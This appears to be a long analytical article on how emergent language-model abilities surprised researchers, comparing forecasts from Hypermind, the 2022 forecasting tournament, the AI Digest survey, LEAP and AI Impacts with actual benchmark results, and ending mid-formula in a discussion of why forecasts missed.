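Language models learned to write before they could reliably do arithmetic. This was unexpected because computers had done sums for decades before they could write a readable paragraph, so it was natural to assume that a machine able to write an essay could also add. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences in 2019 but could not reliably count to ten, according to the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

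*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues, reports GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The full model still got one sum in five wrong, which may be why Mahowald and colleagues counted three-digit addition as something it could not do.

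Ganguli's team compares a model's loss to a season's average temperature, and a single ability to one day's temperature, which varies much more and is harder to forecast. Their other examples also show sharp gains at larger sizes. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU in every version below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

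Some researchers argue that such abilities improve gradually. Even if they are right, a model's falling loss gave nobody a reason to expect that it would learn to write essays before it learned to add.

The ability to explain jokes also arrived out of the expected order. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) quotes a 1970s prediction by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky of a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. By 2022 PaLM could explain a joke, though that is not the same as telling a good one, and it was no closer to physical tasks such as greasing a car. Similarly, progress in language and programming beat the experts' predictions in the 2016 survey, while progress in games and robotics fell behind them.

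### Found only after training

Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but they do not choose its abilities one by one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Because a model accepts any text as input, an ability can stay unknown until somebody types the prompt that brings it out. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a game whose makers trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get the model to discuss any subject they liked. Ganguli's team also found, to its surprise, that as language models grew, they became better at making simple recommendations of items to users, with hardly any training for it.

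Amodei has given similar examples from GPT-3. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a conference talk in which Amodei said that OpenAI found during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. This is a second-hand report of a recollection, but it agrees with what Amodei told Midha. He said the Python "really surprised" him because people believed that such models could not reason at all. Much of the code was simple enough to have been memorized, but the model could also adapt it to situations that appeared nowhere on GitHub, the main public store of code.

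Amodei's team had not planned this ability, but it had a source in the training data. When they checked, perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text they had scraped from the web was Python. The same is presumably true of Italian, since a web crawl contains plenty of it. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, says in Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* that the training text covered far more than anyone had realized.

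Step-by-step reasoning is the best example of an ability that went unnoticed. Researchers discovered it long after OpenAI had built GPT-3, and the model needed no further training to do it. A model may have an ability for months or years before anyone finds the right prompt, so the first demonstration gives only the latest possible date for a jump.

Google's BIG-bench project looked for surprising abilities by asking the research community for difficult and varied tasks, and collected 204 of them. In one, models had to name the film represented by a string of emojis. One of the simplest models began describing a movie about "a man who is a man who is a man". Models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Ethan Dyer, one of the organizers, told Quanta Magazine that the results surprised him even though he had been trying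 to expect surprises. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said he knew of no literature that had even discussed language models doing such things.

The same article describes a DeepMind engineer who got ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. He asked it to run a short program to find the first ten prime numbers, and it printed them faster than a real machine did. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT followed the program, because the first ten primes appear in many texts that it could have drawn on instead. A better test would use an unfamiliar program whose output nobody had published. The imitation of a terminal was still surprising, because nobody had trained the chatbot to do it.

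Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at Microsoft, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures as points, lines and shapes. When he ran the code, he got a crude but recognizable unicorn, and he told an audience in 2023 that he had nearly fallen off his chair. He took the crudeness as a sign that the model had not copied the picture from the internet. According to Communications of the ACM, GPT-4 had learned only from text. To place a horn on a head, it needed some grasp of how the parts of the animal fit together. One drawing cannot show how far that grasp extended, and the model could have gained much of it from text that describes unicorns and code that draws other animals.

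### What Hofstadter, Bengio and Carlini had believed

Several well-known researchers have described their surprise and explained why they had been doubtful, which surveys rarely record. But recollections are weaker evidence than dated forecasts. People tend to misremember what they believed once they know the outcome, few ever attached a probability to their belief, and journalists are more likely to quote someone who was astonished than someone who was not.

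Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that he had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind. He learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he thought of AI as the art of making very rigid systems act as if they were fluid. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that used grammar rules to generate random sentences. Some sounded meaningful, but he concluded that they had no meaning because the words were not connected to anything in the world.

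Chess and Go programs shook his confidence first. Then came better translation, sensible answers to hard questions, and poetry. By the time of the interview, he thought that chatbots' words tracked the world consistently enough that he had to credit them with some meaning. He said so despite having recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for 4. The design surprised him as well. In these networks signals travel in one direction only, and he would never have thought that anything deep could come out of that. (Each chosen word does feed into the choice of the next, though.)

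Hofstadter's change of mind was probably slower and less tidy than the podcast interview suggests. An earlier Quartz interview, *Douglas Hofstadter on why AI is far from intelligent*, supports his claim to have been a doubter. In it, he illustrated everyday judgment with a traffic jam on the way to a talk, where he had to weigh the pressure to arrive against the risk of getting stuck in a muddy median. However, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post about the podcast, notes that he had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, even though he later criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public.

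Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, so he did not doubt neural networks, but he revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he said he had once thought it was between a few decades and a century away, and now thought it was between a few years and a couple of decades away. He wrote that the scientific method behind ChatGPT was not revolutionary, but that the gain from combining it with so much data and computing power was "unexpected". Surprise strengthened his argument for urgent regulation, but that argument did not require him to concede that the method was not revolutionary.

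Bengio and Yann LeCun, another winner of the same award, believed that researchers had mostly worked out the principles behind "intuitive intelligence" but were still missing parts of reasoning. Bengio added that the missing pieces might be close. The third winner, Geoffrey Hinton, thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Unlike the recollections, Bengio's claim was a prediction with a known date.

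Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, reviewed his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had treated them as fun toys with no practical use, and he kept that view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM. When PaLM explained jokes, he thought it was cute and waited for it to do something useful. In about 2021, he thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next word could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that such training would not give a model any internal picture of the world, and that the model would therefore never get beyond simple statistics.

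Carlini changed his mind because models passed every limit he might have set for them and became extremely useful in his own work. His account is better evidence than most recollections because he checked it against what he had said at the time. It also shows that noticing an ability is different from taking it seriously, since he knew about the jokes but did not think they meant anything for practical work.

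### Who expected more from scale

A minority had expected large gains from size. Amodei says in Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that he noticed the effect of scale while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu from late 2014, when everyone around him said the field lacked the right algorithms. He told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. These memories also benefit from hindsight, and he runs a company that depends on the belief. But he also co-authored a document from the time, the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

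That paper's equations predict loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better and to learn more from each example, and they worked out how to divide compute between a bigger network and more text. They calculated that the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer would train a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. Those who expected scale to improve models were right, but they later revised their advice on how to divide the compute. By 2023 Amodei was telling Midha that parameters and data should each grow as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute would mean ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

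Gwern had been highly skeptical when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and came round during the 2010s. GPT-3 still surprised him. He had thought that the gains were already slowing down and that further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. Instead the curve carried on. He extended it with a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here L is loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give about 1.24. Gwern wrote that he did not know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

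He did make some firmer guesses. Reading the graphs by eye, he expected models to solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style pronoun problems, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He also thought Google Brain and DeepMind would be slow to follow, because DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence piece by piece from the right algorithms. But the early believers were much better at predicting that models would improve than at predicting which abilities they would gain. His main claim, that sophisticated behavior would emerge as networks grew, was too general to show that models would write Python in 2020 or reason step by step in 2022.

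### Mathematics and code after 2023

By late 2023 some observers thought the surprises were over. Communications of the ACM reported that Bill Gates expected the abilities of these systems to have peaked, and that GPT-5 would not surpass GPT-4. Hendler did not foresee "significant surprises" either, and expected language models to develop mostly into systems for particular problems.

Carlini's March 2025 essay reports that models could by then solve mathematics problems suited to a beginning PhD student and program about as well as experts in coding competitions. Six months earlier, he recalls, people had been saying that progress had plateaued. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 showed that a model could improve by training on its own output. To make r1, DeepSeek gave an existing model hard problems and trained it to do more of what it had done when it answered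 correctly. Researchers had long used similar methods for games such as Go. Mathematics and programming suit this training because software can often check an answer automatically, which may explain why progress there was so fast.

The timing surprised people who had expected a plateau, and the method also surprised those who had expected progress to depend on ever larger networks. Carlini lists other supposed limits that models had already partly crossed. One was that they could not learn a new task from very little data, but o3 solved visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark with fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. Another was that they could not do better than their training data, but models trained on the games of weaker chess players learned to play better than in any game they had seen.

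Amodei was less surprised by the pace. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that over the previous three years, models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to the beginnings of PhD and professional work as he had expected, give or take a year or two. He said they had gone even further in code, and he doubted that he would have predicted that.

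## Forecasts compared with results, 2016 to 2026

Few people who remember being astonished by language models had written down what they expected. But since 2016, several groups have collected dated forecasts from AI researchers, professional forecasters and interested members of the public. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked against results to show roughly who was surprised, and by how much.

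### Surprise in bits

Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome the probability p, and the outcome then happens. Information theorists measure the surprise as

S = −log₂ p

The unit of surprise is the bit. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one quarter carries 2, and one eighth carries 3. Each further bit halves the probability, like one more head in a run of coin tosses.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how this works. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 169 forecasters for it. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were superforecasters. Among much else, they estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research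 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, so their surprise was

−log₂ 0.023 ≈ 5.4 bits

The domain experts had given the result a probability of 8.6%, or 3.5 bits of surprise. It was about as surprising to them as three or four heads in a row, and to the superforecasters as five or six.

Both groups also underestimated models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. The superforecasters' surprise was 3.4 bits on MATH, 3.8 on MMLU and 2.3 on QuALITY, and the experts' was 2.2, 2.0 and 1.2. The results on the four questions were not independent, because they all depended on AI systems getting better at language and reasoning. Anyone who had known the MATH result in advance would have raised their other forecasts too. Adding up the bits, which gives totals of 15 for the superforecasters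 and 9 for the experts, therefore exaggerates the surprise. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions.

With test scores, the number of bits also depends on how wide a range counts as the outcome. Any exact score is unlikely under a sensible forecast, while "at least 60%" may be likely. The Olympiad question doesn't have this problem because an AI either reached gold by a given date or did not.

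One large surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives each of 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance should expect about one to happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and finding them takes more than one tournament.

### The forecasters and their questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested whether a system could classify small pictures slightly altered to fool it, and whether it could recognize what was happening in short videos.

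Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyze the answers. The questions covered benchmarks, risks, revenue and public opinion, and were meant to track a worldview like that of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

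The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, since mid-2025. The institute puts new questions to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and sometimes repeats earlier ones.

The table compares the forecasts with the results. For the tournament, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
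|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered pictures (CIFAR-10), June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Short videos (Something Something v2), June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened |
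| Tournament, 2022 | The MATH score that models reached | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Happened |
| Tournament, 2022 | The MMLU score that models reached | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Happened |
| Tournament, 2022 | The QuALITY score that models reached | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Happened |
| AI Digest, 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
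| AI Digest, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
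| LEAP, 2026 | Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Twelve of the rows give a numerical forecast for a date that has passed. Nine of those forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly.

### Minerva and the MATH forecast

When the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. They expected it to rise to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found this hard to believe. He wrote at the time that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and that the forecasts had led him to expect faster progress. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

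Google reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, its mathematical version of PaLM, on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025.

Any comparison at a single date depends on when developers happen to publish, and here one day made a large difference. Until Minerva, the record was still about 7%, so if the deadline had fallen one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. But the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were too low with either deadline, because Minerva had already beaten the 21% and 31% expected in those years.

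MMLU scores also rose faster than expected. Both results were above the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. If they had left 5% for scores above each range, each result carried at least 4.3 bits of surprise. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, so some forecasters may have been less confident than their entries suggest. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 with a tool that had no such limit. They gave about a 75% chance that this score would still be below what Minerva reached in 2022.

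The vision forecasts were much closer, and the score on altered pictures was lower than expected. The forecasters made their large errors on the two benchmarks where language models were improving, so they had not simply been too cautious about machine learning in general.

### Better forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, a few weeks after Minerva. By June 2023, the best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 trained further on step-by-step solutions, and GPT-4 itself held the MMLU record. He had put the chance of a lower score at 41% for MATH and 66% for MMLU, so both results were near the middle of what he expected. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made similar predictions, which Steinhardt judged slightly better than his own.

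The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but their MMLU forecast was far too low. Their central estimate in July was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

The better forecasts show that it was possible to predict the pace a year ahead, but they came after a shock and covered only two benchmarks. They also relied on strict rules about which scores counted. The team behind the 69.6% score had another method that scored about 10 points higher, but the contest excluded it because it used training data the rules did not allow. In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that let it run programs. That score would not have counted either, because the rules excluded calculators.

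The tournament's participants had the same warning when they registered their forecasts, in two stages around July and October 2022, and at least one cited the Hypermind result as a reason not to underestimate progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Some may not have had time to take that score into account. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, but still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance.

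Access to information was also unequal, and an outcome that is very surprising to the public can be unsurprising to a few people inside the industry. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

When the Forecasting Research Institute analyzed the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The superforecasters and the experts had almost identical overall scores for accuracy on those questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were.

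Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The comparison is a little unfair, because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of their forecasts did somewhat better than the no-change rule but showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

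### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey's 421 respondents were not typical of researchers or of the public. Most found it through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030, so this group was probably more likely than most to overestimate the coming year's progress.

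Epoch AI judged the median forecast basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and well below the actual result on Cybench. Its verdict on OSWorld now looks generous, because the best known score at the time was 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6%, more than 12 points above the forecast. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the respondents had been forecasting the score on a somewhat different test.

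The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. The accurate figure of 40% came from combining both sets of forecasts.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case in these records of forecasters overestimating progress in coding. Respondents expected models to solve 88% of its problems by the end of the year, but the best score was 80.9%, which was still 9 points higher than o3's.

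Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue, so the SWE-bench Verified ranges were if anything too wide. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range.

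The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The three companies' combined annualized revenue rose to almost five times its level of a year earlier, about twice the median forecast. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains only part of the gap. Respondents also expected three times as many Americans to call technology the country's most important problem as actually did. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore did not guarantee accurate forecasts of customer spending or public concern.

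Respondents to the survey also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity during the year, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, for surprises of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7 bits. Even the largest is smaller than the superforecasters' surprise on any of the tournament's four AI questions. The ratings are a company's judgments about its own products, which are weaker evidence than scores on a fixed test.

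### What the LEAP panel has predicted

LEAP's clearest test so far concerns the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures it on software tasks. When the panel's eighth round opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours.

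On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, this passed the public's full-year forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts'. The record can only rise, so the public's forecast was already too low. The other two forecasts could still be close if no later model does much better.

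The panel's first round, in the summer of 2025, included a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Nobody can score those answers yet, but the organizers repeated the question in 2026. The scale puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

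On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. For example, they expect a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful than experts on every AI question with a known result.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 and 2022 surveys described in the previous section, has since run two more. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and conducted a fourth survey in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the results of the fourth survey. The questions have changed little, so it is possible to follow opinion over time. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to the earlier ones.

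These surveys include forecasts for particular abilities as well as for human-level AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Even so, models were writing simple sorting algorithms years before the respondents expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly than they predicted.

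Some researchers had begun to predict earlier dates before GPT-3 existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019, some of whom had also answered in 2016. They expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. By 2022, the typical estimate for a machine that could answer open-ended questions had apparently fallen from about ten years to about three, and for one that could write a top-forty song from about ten years to about five. The language forecasts were still too late, since by the time AI Impacts published the 2022 results, models already had at least one ability that respondents seem to have placed about five years away.

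Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave at least an even chance that, by 2028, AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model. The fine-tuning date may well have been too late. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and at the end of 2025 the best system's average score on the benchmark was above the human experts' baseline. But that average covered only five of the seven tasks, so it does not settle whether the date was too late.

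The 2023 respondents expected machines to take much longer to do original mathematics. According to VentureBeat, they estimated 22 years (about 2045) for proving theorems that a top journal would publish, and 27 years (about 2050) for solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. They made these forecasts less than two years before AI systems reached Olympiad gold, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what is out of reach in 2026.

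### How the date for human-level AI moved

AI Impacts' best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

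Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, combine the curves and read off the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining require judgment. The resulting date is one point on a very wide curve, which in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

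The table shows how the 50% date and the date for the full automation of labor have moved. The figures for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey taken | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | See below | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
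| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some later papers give the 2022 date as 2060. For 2016, the median answer on full automation was 100 years, but this isn't comparable with the other dates because it is a median of individual answers, while they come from combined curves.

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 37. Six years of that drop came from the passage of time, so opinion had hardly changed. The wait then fell to 24 years in the 2023 survey and 18 in the next. The largest revision came between mid-2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is the best sign that these systems surprised researchers as a group, not only the few whom journalists interviewed. But each survey reached a different set of people, so some of the change may reflect who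 answered.

The selection of respondents could make the forecast dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it used 1,580. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

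Forecasts depend heavily on who answers. The AI Digest's respondents used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as the latest AI Impacts survey, at about the same time. Half of them expected it by 2030, 12 years earlier than the 2042 date from the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed. In 2026, LEAP's experts considered an apparently easier target, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, eight years later than the AI Impacts date for machines that can do everything.

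Short-term results barely help in deciding whether to trust the forecasters who expect high-level machine intelligence soon or those who expect it later. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected it by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the year's benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can also predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about how much we can learn from them about human-level AI.

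### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The other milestone in the table, full automation of labor, is the point at which unaided machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence.

Taken literally, the two answers conflict. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, so slow adoption should not affect either answer. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, and employers, regulators and customers may take decades to accept a new technology.

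AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to reconcile the two dates. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that those asked about occupations have tended to give much later dates in every survey. The wording may also affect what people imagine. "Every task" may suggest separate pieces of work with clear instructions, many of them done at a desk, while "every occupation" is more likely to bring to mind a nurse or an electrician, including the parts of the job that nobody lists. If so, people asked about "every task" fail to imagine the hardest tasks. This is only a plausible guess. AI Impacts' researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

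Quoting only 2047 as the researchers' forecast means choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Adamczewski suggests combining the two sets of answers. Researchers' answers differed by half a century depending on the wording, but with either wording they came to expect human-level AI sooner, and that direction of change is more dependable than either date. From 2022 to 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved about 12 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. By December 2024, they had moved another 5 and 18 years earlier, respectively.

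## Why the forecasts missed, in both directions

Forecasters underestimated language models but overestimated progress in some other areas. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected AI to progress faster in robotics and games than it did, and the Hypermind forecasters expected image classifiers to cope slightly better with altered pictures than they did. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasts for clean energy were far too hopeful. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

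A good explanation of the errors in AI forecasts therefore has to account for why progress beat expectations in language and mathematics but fell short in other fields. Researchers have suggested several causes, but none fits every case.

### Spending on training runs

Tournament participants thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million, and Amodei guessed in late 2024 that the leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion. Executives seldom explain what such figures include, but the forecast was clearly too low. Forecasters who underestimate the size of training runs will also underestimate the models they produce.

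However, the error in spending looks too small to explain the error in abilities. In the formula Gwern used, loss is proportional to compute^−0.048, so ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 10%. Models also kept improving in 2025, perhaps without much larger training runs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, doubts that any leading company ran one that year much larger than the run for GPT-4.5, released in February, though it says it is extremely uncertain about this.

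Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a better test because its forecast of spending was roughly right. It estimated when companies could train an AI with human-level abilities. Cotra made five guesses at how much compute this would take, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average. She then estimated how long compute would take to grow from GPT-3's level to the amount needed, and got a median date of 2053.

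Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with a later analysis by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Her estimates of spending growth and the falling price of compute were close. It is too early to check her forecast date, but Astral Codex Ten judges it about twenty years too late, since most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If that judgment is right, she must have been wrong about something other than spending or compute prices.

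### Several modest improvements at once

Minerva combined a large existing model with extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step written working, and a vote among many sampled answers. None of these was dramatic alone, but such gains tend to multiply, so a forecaster who considered them separately could easily miss their combined effect. Three improvements that each double what a given amount of compute can achieve produce an eightfold gain together.

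Cotra made this kind of error. Her model tracked "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. In Crox's comparison, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows nearly 11-fold. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow only 1.3-fold a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold under her assumption and 243-fold at the newer rate.

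The effect on the date is easy to estimate. If G is the total gain needed and a the yearly growth in efficiency, then

years needed = ln G / ln(3.6 × a)

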